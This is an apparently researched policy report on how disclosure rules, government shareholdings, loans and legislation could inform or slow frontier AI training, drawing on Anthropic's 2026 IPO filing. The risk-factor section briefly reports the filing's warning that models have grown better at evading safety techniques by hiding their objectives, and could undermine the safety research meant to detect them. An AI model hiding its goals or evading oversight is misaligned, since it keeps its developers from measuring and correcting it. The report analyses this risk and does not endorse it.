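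Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, the most important new number in the disclosure. The payments are spread over about two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and total about 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. By contrast, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn in June, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

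The table shows how far these and other disclosures would take a regulator whose job was to supervise training.

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What the regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Computing commitments | $895.4 billion in total | How much capacity arrives each quarter, and how much of it is for training |
| Suppliers | At least $389.9 billion promised to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, with smaller deals at Nscale and Lambda | Which sites will host the largest training runs |
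| Research computing | $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion to serve customers | The size, start and length of each planned run |
| AI's share of the work | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 | How much faster research is going, and how people check the code |
| Safety policy | Anthropic may "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress | The estimates behind that warning, and test results for unreleased models |
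| Governance | An independent trust elects most directors; the founders control most other votes | Who can stop a training run, and on what evidence |

The research computing figures come closest to describing training. Four-fifths of Anthropic's spending on the two kinds of computing went on developing future models. At $6.9 billion a year per gigawatt, the price of its first TPU lease, $9.7 billion would rent roughly 2.8 gigawatts for six months. The true capacity was probably smaller, since cloud companies also charge for buildings and electricity. But the same spending could have paid for one enormous training run or thousands of small experiments, and the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator. No published account of the filings gives the size or date of a planned run.

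Anthropic added the warning about accelerated progress in the November amendment, a week after the first version. It wrote that internal estimates and its expectations for future models suggested it might soon reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. The threshold covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and reaching it would trigger extra safety requirements. This warning is more useful to a regulator than most of the financial data.

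### What the risk factors told investors

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page disclosure document, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, which was more than 250 pages long. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

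Some warnings describe problems that already exist. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Claude performs a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could undermine the work meant to detect it. The company also wrote that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It added that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

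A long list of risks protects the company, because investors can hardly complain later about a danger it disclosed. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every risk, which makes it harder for readers to tell which ones the company considers likely. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too.

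### What OpenAI and SpaceX have filed

SpaceX went public in June 2026, so it has published a registration statement and now has to report regularly. It also builds rockets and runs a satellite internet service, so its company-wide totals are less informative about AI training than Anthropic's. The same is true of the company-wide totals of Alphabet and Meta, which have been listed for years.

OpenAI has submitted a confidential draft but not published it. In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that OpenAI was expected to list in 2027. Until then, the public will know much less about OpenAI's commitments and losses than about Anthropic's, except where listed partners such as Microsoft and Oracle must disclose their side of a deal.

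This unevenness is a serious weakness for a regulator. A developer decides when to go public, and one with rich private investors can wait. If the SEC demanded unusually detailed information about training, OpenAI would have a reason to wait longer.

### How investors and critics responded

Opposition to the listing began before the public filing. In October New York City comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees the city's public pension funds, asked Anthropic to pause its offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic opened talks with him that week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), but went ahead with the listing. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged the underwriter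 Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale, then wrote to prospective investors on 10 November advising caution. Officials in five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to explain how it could warn of catastrophe and still sell shares, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026).

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised the most prominent protest, the MisAnthropic Statement, published on 18 November, the day before trading began. The signers said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to unilaterally pause development. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

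The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a leader of a movement that wants AI to develop faster. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous could still agree that Anthropic's safety branding was misleading, but they would struggle to agree on what the company should do instead.

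None of this visibly hurt the sale. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above it by 4 December. Anthropic's slowing growth and costs, along with general market sentiment, could all have moved the shares. Nobody can observe the price Anthropic would have got without the warnings or the statement, so a successful sale does not prove that investors ignored them.

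Even investors who worry about AI catastrophe might not pay less for Anthropic's shares. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Refusing to buy the shares would not protect her, and the money she kept would be worthless in that outcome too. She would sensibly compare the shares with other investments on the assumption that humanity survives. But an accident that led to lawsuits or a ban on Anthropic's products would hurt the company and leave her other investments intact. Investors therefore have much more financial reason to demand protection against moderate accidents than against the worst ones.

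Many pension funds track a stock market index, so they will have to buy Anthropic's shares when the index includes them, even if they would rather refuse. A comptroller can then vote the fund's shares and complain, but cannot outvote the founders on most matters.

### Whether a listing adds pressure to grow or adds scrutiny

*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that being a public company would test Anthropic's promise to put safety before commercial success. The filing supports part of their concern. In it, Anthropic wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. If it paused training for long, its models could become obsolete while its bills stayed the same.

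But most of this pressure comes from the computing contracts, many of which Anthropic signed while it was private. The listing adds a daily share price that employees, lenders and business partners can see. It also gave the company a lot of cash, which makes a temporary fall in sales easier to survive.

Research on other companies gives mixed guidance. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that American public companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. They attributed this to managers' concern for short-term profits. On that evidence, a listing might slow a developer's spending on computers. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed their offerings with companies that withdrew theirs because the market had fallen. Those that listed later produced less influential patents, and many of their best inventors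 left. If a frontier developer similarly lost experienced safety researchers, it would become less careful even if nobody intended it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

Anthropic is an unusual case for both studies because its shareholders cannot remove its leaders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company still has wide leeway to decide what counts as benefiting society. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

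The listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting their duty to balance profit with public benefit. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of it to bring such a suit, but in a listed one, $2 million of shares is enough. At the first day's closing price, that was about 20,600 shares, which a small pension fund or a wealthy critic could afford. The suit would be hard to win, since courts will generally accept any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in the outcome, but it could make internal documents public.

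On balance, the listing has increased scrutiny of Anthropic more clearly than it has increased pressure on the company. The public can now read audited accounts and a warning about accelerating AI research, and more people have the right to sue. But nobody has shown that the scrutiny has changed a decision about training. Anthropic did not delay its offering for the comptroller, and it has not announced a slower schedule since.

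### Whether the SEC could require disclosure about training

Most securities disclosure depends on whether information is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. A 2% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, which would matter to investors in a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

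A training run can clearly be material to investors. The $1.7 billion cost of a three-month run on Anthropic's first TPU fleet is a tenth of one quarter's revenue, and the next model's quality affects all later sales. Yet a company could probably satisfy investors by reporting its total research spending and warning that a run might fail. Investors do not need to know the number of operations or the start date. A danger that falls entirely on outsiders is material only if it eventually harms the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

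The SEC could issue guidance explaining when training is material, as it did for climate risks in 2010, or question individual companies during its reviews. It publishes its correspondence from these reviews no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends, so its questions to Anthropic could become public as early as mid-December 2026. The SEC would need a new rule to obtain specific numbers from every listed developer.

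The SEC's climate disclosure rule shows how easily such a rule can fail. In March 2024 the agency voted 3–2 to make listed companies report material climate risks and, for many larger ones, their material greenhouse gas emissions. It relied on its general power to protect investors, without a specific instruction from Congress. States and business groups sued at once, arguing that the agency was making environmental policy, and the SEC suspended the rule in April. After a change of administration, it stopped defending the rule in March 2025. That September the federal appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence, and the rule has never taken effect.

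A training rule based on the same general power would face the same objections. The SEC's current leaders are also unlikely to propose one. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, wants shorter disclosures that focus on material information.

In 2010, Congress gave the SEC a firmer basis for its conflict minerals rule by ordering it to make companies investigate whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo or neighbouring countries. Under the 2012 rule, a company first checks whether its products need any of these minerals, then asks where they came from. If they may have come from the region, the company has to trace its suppliers and publish a report.

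Manufacturers challenged the SEC's conflict minerals rule on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 and again in 2015 that the government could not make a company state that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", but it upheld most of the rule. The court thought the statement forced companies to condemn themselves morally. By analogy, a requirement to publish how much compute a developer used would be easier to defend than one to label a model "not found to be safe".

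The conflict minerals rule changed companies' behaviour, but not as Congress had hoped. Around 1,000 companies file reports each year, and many smelters now accept outside audits to keep their customers. But some buyers avoided the region, and many miners lost their income. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in 2016 that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines. GAO concluded in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo and had probably helped spread it around small gold mines, whose output is easier to smuggle. AI developers might also change what they report more than what they do, for example by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

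Disclosure worked better in American mines. The same 2010 law required listed mining companies to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the records online. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and three co-authors compared mines whose owners had to comply with mines whose owners did not. They found that the rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, but also slightly lowered productivity. This is the best evidence that drawing investors' attention to safety information can make a company more careful.

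The mining rule could rely on government inspectors who were already visiting the mines and recording violations in a standard way. No inspector counts dangerous behaviour in AI training runs, so each developer would choose its own measures. An AI disclosure rule would probably work better if an independent body first defined the tests and checked the results.

A new law from Congress would be the safest basis for a training rule. Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026, and many of them oppose speeding up AI development. But the party has no comprehensive AI programme, and President Trump could veto a bill.

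Even with a secure legal basis, disclosure through SEC filings would be public. A developer that announced the date, location and size of its next training run would help its competitors, and perhaps thieves hoping to steal the model. A confidential report to a safety regulator would avoid this and could also cover unlisted developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried that approach. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

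## Intel and OpenAI: government shareholdings and conditions on public money

A government that puts its own money into a company can set terms in return, even when no suspicious foreign investor or unsafe loan is involved. The United States did this with chipmakers under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered $39 billion to companies that built factories in the country. Intel was due to receive up to $7.865 billion under a November 2024 agreement. In August 2025 the government used its remaining support for Intel to buy shares in the company. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have since suggested that the public should also own part of the AI developers.

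### The conditions on Intel's grant

A company that accepts a CHIPS Act grant may not materially expand its chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Commerce Department set the exact limits in 2023. The company may not add factory space that raises a plant's capacity by more than 5% if the plant makes advanced chips, or 10% if it makes older kinds. It may build a new plant for older kinds of chip only if at least 85% of the output will go into products used in the host country. Another condition restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign companies.

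Recipients must tell the department about planned expansions, and the department can also investigate on its own initiative. If it finds a violation, the recipient has 45 days to show that it has abandoned the plan. If it doesn't, the department can recover the whole grant.

Having to repay a grant is a serious threat to a company that needs the money, but Anthropic now has enough cash to repay one the size of Intel's if it wants to escape a condition attached to it.

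### What the government got for $8.9 billion

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August reports that the government agreed to pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. About $5.7 billion of this was grant money that Intel had not yet received. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the government, and Intel put the corresponding shares in escrow until it receives that money. The whole stake came to 9.9% of the company.

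The Commerce Department gave up most of its conditions as part of the deal. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, it dropped the project milestones that Intel had to reach before each payment, its claim to a share of the projects' surplus cash, and workforce requirements beyond those in existing law. It kept the limits on foreign expansion and joint research and the ban on using the money for dividends or share buybacks, and it can still demand repayment if Intel breaches them. But the department paid out the $5.7 billion at once, so it can no longer withhold that money if Intel falls behind on its factories.

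As a shareholder, the government got very little say in return. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government must vote as Intel's board recommends, except when:

- the vote concerns an action that would violate the share agreement
- a proposal would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government
- a proposal would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement

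The government also received a warrant, a right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. This discourages Intel from reducing its stake below that level, although the warrant gives the government no vote on the decision. If Intel's shares were then trading at $50, the government could make about $7.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

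An AI developer could issue a similar warrant that takes effect if it starts a training run above a set size without an outside safety test. This would be a better deterrent than having to repay a grant, because the penalty would grow with the company's value.

The government has more influence over Intel than its formal rights give it. Two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no Intel shares, Trump publicly called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Intel warned its investors that the government's stake, together with its power over laws and regulations, might deter other companies from doing deals with Intel. It also warned that a court or a later administration could find the purchase unauthorised.

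The Commerce Department used the same method again in May 2026, when it agreed to give about $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in exchange for shares (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

### The special share in US Steel

The government put no money into US Steel but obtained much more control. It received one "golden share" as a condition of Nippon Steel's takeover in June 2025. Cravath, a law firm, notes that the share reportedly confers no economic benefit and that the government cannot sell it.

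The share's power comes from US Steel's charter. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* lists the decisions that need consent, including cutting promised investment, closing plants before certain dates, moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh and buying competing American businesses. Any such action without consent is legally void. While Trump is president, he or a person he names must give the consent. Afterwards, the power passes to the Commerce and Treasury departments.

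The administration has used these rights. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company that Trump would block the plan. In a letter that November, Trump (2025) named a Commerce Department official to exercise the consent rights and appointed another, David Shapiro, to US Steel's board. Unlike at Intel, the government therefore has a director who can see US Steel's plans before the company acts on them.

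American officials had rarely used such shares before. David Plotinsky, a former head of the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that it "is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews". If a developer had no foreign buyer, the administration would need some other source of leverage over it.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in leading AI companies, under which, he told reporters, "the American public essentially becomes a partner". OpenAI had been discussing a version of this idea with the White House for more than a year. The company would donate stock to a fund that let Americans share in AI companies' profits, similar to the "Public Wealth Fund" it had proposed in a policy paper that April. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump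 administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that Sam Altman considers a public financial stake the best way to share the gains from AI.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. The talks were at an early stage and might lead to 5% stakes in other developers. A deal could require an act of Congress.

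They have produced no publicly known agreement since. The cost of including Anthropic has risen. A 5% stake in the company was worth about $48 billion in July and $87.5 billion at the close of its first day of trading in November. If OpenAI gives the government a significant stake before going public, its prospectus will have to describe the terms.

Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the government to take a much larger stake. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, released on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call (2026). Newsday reports that companies that reach the threshold later would also owe the tax, and that Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion at the time, so his estimate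 must include the big listed technology companies.

A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. It would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Fortune (2026) reports that the government would also get equal board seats.

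The tax would not reduce a developer's cash, so it would not directly cut its training budget. But a company that paid in new shares would have to double its share count to give the fund half of the company, which would halve every existing shareholder's stake. Investors in a start-up approaching $200 million of sales would expect this and pay much less for its shares. The tax could therefore make it harder for new developers to raise capital, while companies that fund training from their own earnings would be less affected.

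A person quoted in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) said Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government shares. The article treats this as a refusal, but the absence of talks doesn't show that Anthropic refused. Anthropic did have reason to be wary, because in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company insisted on limits to military use.

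### What each kind of share would do about a larger training run

Shareholders normally have no vote on whether a developer starts a training run with ten times the compute of its last one. They elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, while the board and managers run the business. A government stake would affect the decision only if its terms changed this arrangement.

| Design | Example | Would the government learn of the run in advance? | Could it stop the run? |
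|---|---|---|---|
| Shares without independent votes | Intel | No | No |
| Shares with votes and half the board seats | Sanders's proposed fund | Yes, if the board discusses the run | Only if the run needs board approval |
| Special share with vetoes | US Steel | Yes, if the charter requires consent for large runs | Yes, by refusing consent |

The stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would probably belong in the first row. Even if the government could vote its shares freely, a 5% stake would rarely decide a vote. A donated stake also gives the government less to bargain with than Intel's grant did, because there are no payments to withhold.

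Half the board seats would matter more. A tied vote normally fails, so the government's directors could block approval of a training run. They could not order managers to halt a run already under way, because the other directors could tie that vote too. Managers could avoid the board by treating the run as ordinary research, unless the company's rules required the directors to approve large runs. At Anthropic, a fund with half the ordinary shares would not automatically gain control unless Congress overrode the founders' majority of the votes.

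A special share would be the most precise of the three. The charter could require government consent for any training run above, for example, 10²⁷ operations, and for moving such a run to another company. But the penalty in US Steel's charter, which makes unauthorised actions void, would work poorly here. A court can treat an unauthorised merger as if it never happened, but a trained model would still exist after the training was declared void. The government would need to know about the run in time to seek a court order, or have the right to take custody of the model.

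Presidents would also use the veto to advance their own policies. At US Steel, the administration has used its power to keep plants running and investment high. Trump wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so he might use a special share in OpenAI to stop the company from slowing down. That share would not bind Alphabet or Meta unless they had issued similar ones.

### Whether a public stake would help regulators

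Supporters of government shareholdings want the public to share in the profits and the government to have more information and influence. The public's return depends heavily on the proposal. If a fund earned 4% a year and paid it all out, each of America's roughly 130 million households would get about $13 a year from a $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI, or about $2,150 from Sanders's $7 trillion fund. The second figure assumes that the tax and the new voting rights would not reduce the value of the shares.

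Owning shares in a company does not guarantee a government information about its plans. Under the Intel deal, the US government owns almost a tenth of the company but has no right to see its plans. A shareholder in a Delaware company can ask to inspect certain records for a proper purpose, but the company can resist in court. A law requiring all developers to report their large training runs would be simpler and would also cover companies in which the government owns no shares.

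The government can also influence developers in which it owns no stake, such as Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, then lifted the controls on 1 July.

The main objection to government shareholdings is that a state that profits from AI may regulate it less. A 5% stake would add little to this temptation, because the federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, and 5% of the after-tax profit is worth only about another 4 cents per dollar of profit. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's July valuation by a fifth, the government's stake would lose about $8.5 billion. The same percentage fall across Sanders's fund would cost $1.4 trillion, and households would see the loss in their dividends. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and governors who cut it have faced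 angry voters.

Research on public utilities gives some support to this concern. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) found that American power plants and water utilities owned by governments were more likely than privately owned ones to break environmental and drinking water laws, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. This is imperfect evidence about a small federal stake, since those governments ran the utilities themselves and the regulators did not share in any profits.

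Officials might also favour companies that the government partly owns. A government with shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic would still decide which of them won federal contracts. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the reason to prefer one, but leave a reason to protect the group from newer competitors. Abu Dhabi's MGX, which has invested in three rival developers, has the same kind of interest, but it does not write the rules for them.

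### Federal loans and guarantees

Federal credit for AI has mostly gone to electricity. In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for the utility American Electric Power to upgrade about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. The next month it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power. Utilities that borrow through the programme must pass the financial benefit on to their customers. These terms apply to the companies that supply the power and not to developers that use it to train models.

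Support for data centres could reach developers more directly. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to offer financial support for large data centre projects, which could include loans, guarantees and grants. The order contained no conditions on model safety. It also revoked an order by President Biden that would have required developers building on federal land to meet security standards and supply clean power.

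In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper for the company to borrow money for chips. She withdrew the remark after criticism, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

A debt guarantee could give the government real bargaining power. If a guarantee cut the interest rate from 8.5% to 5.75% on the $4.5 billion of Anthropic's chip debt that Broadcom did not protect, Anthropic would save about $124 million a year. Anthropic might well agree to report its large training runs in return, because reporting would cost far less, but it would not accept a long pause in training for that amount.

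Loan guarantees also make training easier to finance, because they bring in lenders who would otherwise refuse or charge more. A government that offered guarantees in return for limits on training would therefore be helping companies finance the activity it wanted to reduce. Offering them in return for security rules or reporting makes more sense. Congress would also have to agree, because federal agencies generally need an appropriation to cover the expected losses on the loans they guarantee.

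### A direct legal limit

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would limit AI development directly, regardless of who owns or finances the developer. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes this definition broader than the usual one.

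The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

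The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this part would outlaw existing models. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its reading is convincing. One of the characteristics is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the bill's sponsors said in September that current models can automate such research. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code that month.

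Lenders and investors would have to take the bill seriously, because it forbids anyone to "fund" a prohibited system and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. A bank that financed Anthropic's chips would have to find out what the models running on them could do. A developer could not avoid the funding ban by switching to another American lender, since the ban would apply to both, and training with its own earnings would break the ban on development. Developers abroad could continue, although the bill directs the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls against them.

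Such a law would slow training far more than a shareholding would, but passing one is much harder than acquiring shares. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Opponents argue that China would continue while American developers stopped. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

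Public stakes attract broader support because politicians can back them for different reasons. Commenting on Sanders's proposal, Trump said their economic views were in some ways not "that far apart". Both think the public should get some of the money. Sanders also wants the shares to carry the power to block a developer's decisions, whereas Trump has publicly described a partnership. OpenAI might withdraw its offer if the shares came with vetoes.

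The Democratic majorities in the new Congress improve the chances of a legal limit, even though Trump could veto it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. The original bill uses that term once without defining it, so the sponsors would still have to decide which uses of AI in research to forbid.

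## How long a shortage of money would delay training

Financial measures short of an outright ban mostly make a developer's funding more expensive, reduce it or slow its growth. The simple calculations below illustrate roughly how long each effect would delay training, but they are not forecasts. They assume at first that the developer cannot replace the lost money, move computers from other work or find a cheaper way to train.

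### More expensive debt

Take the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for Anthropic's chips, and suppose the borrower repays it in five equal annual payments. If L is the loan and r the interest rate, each payment is:

L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵)

The payment is about $8.1 billion at 5.75%, the rate on most of the debt that Broadcom backs, and about $8.8 billion at 8.5%, the rate on the unprotected debt. A developer that could afford only the lower payment could borrow only about $32.1 billion at the higher rate, and so would get 7% less equipment.

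The interest rate rises by nearly half in this example, but the effect is small because most of each payment repays the loan itself. Even at 15% interest, the same budget would buy 79% of the equipment. The example also exaggerates what Anthropic would lose without Broadcom's backstop. Epoch AI points out that the gap between the two rates is the most the backstop could be worth, because the unprotected lenders get their money back last.

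### Losing part of the funding

Suppose a developer's spending on training multiplies by g each year, and a government permanently removes a share s of it. The developer then reaches each level of spending later than planned:

delay in years = −ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(g)

A developer that loses half its money has to double its spending to get back to where it would have been. If spending triples every year, doubling takes about 7.6 months, and the developer stays that far behind its original plan from then on.

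The best current figure for g is 3.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together imply that spending grows about 3.4-fold. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found slower growth over a longer period, estimating that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

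Growth in spending differs between developers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to training spending, but they give a reasonable range for g.

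| Share of funding lost for good | Delay if spending grows 3-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 24 days | 21 days | 19 days |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 2.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 6.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 22 months | 20 months |

The 7% loss from more expensive debt would therefore delay a typical frontier developer by about three weeks. MGX and QIA probably supplied less than a tenth of the money in the four private rounds of 2026. Losing a full tenth would delay training by about a month.

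### Slower growth

If a developer's spending triples each year, it reaches ten times today's level in about 2.1 years. If spending doubles each year, that takes 3.3 years. At Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth, it takes 1.8 years, so a fall from that rate to twofold growth would delay the tenfold increase by about 18 months.

A lower growth rate eventually delays training more than a single cut because the delay keeps growing. A developer whose spending grows 3.5-fold a year will reach every later target 6.6 months late if it loses half its funding once. If its growth instead falls to twofold a year, it will reach ten times today's spending 18 months late and a hundred times three years late. The slower growth causes a longer delay than the halving for any target above about 2.4 times today's spending.

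This favours measures that limit how quickly funding can grow. A surcharge on interest mostly has a one-time effect. If each bank's lending to one borrower is capped at a share of the bank's capital, a bank at the cap can increase that lending only as fast as its capital grows, though other lenders could make up the difference.

Growth in the labs' computing power will probably slow even without a shortage of money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. World spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion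 a year, and Epoch AI thinks it could keep more than doubling only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Construction times also slow growth. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year between planning a project and using it. At OpenAI's growth rate at the time, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would push that to about 2035. A financial restriction does not lengthen this delay if it only removes money that the developer could not yet have spent.

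However, if spending grew more slowly, later cuts would cause longer delays. If spending only doubled each year, losing half the funding would set a developer back a year rather than 6.6 months.

### Replacing the money

A developer that loses one source of money can usually replace some of it. Suppose a government blocks 20% of a developer's funding, and the developer replaces three-quarters of the lost money with loans at 8.5% instead of 5.75%. It is still missing 5% of its funding, and the replacement money buys 7% less than the original would have. The developer therefore gets about 6% less equipment, and the delay falls from 65 days to about 18.

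Judging by what happened after the 2013 leveraged lending guidance, three-quarters is probably too low for a leading developer and too high for a borrower with poor credit.

Developers' own sales are a growing source of money to replace lost investment. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But much of this revenue already goes toward existing expenses.

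### Using the same computers differently

A developer can also protect its training by shifting computing away from customers. Anthropic spent about four times as much on research computing as on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it had lost 7% of that combined budget, it could have avoided cutting research by reducing the computing for customers by about a third. To do the same after a 20% loss, it would have had to stop serving customers almost entirely.

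Because customers want more tokens than the industry can supply, a developer that moves chips to training loses sales that would have helped pay for more chips. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold.

A developer may have more flexibility within its research budget, where it could run fewer small experiments and use the machines for its largest training run. But developers find better training methods through experiments, so cutting them would help the current model but set back later ones.

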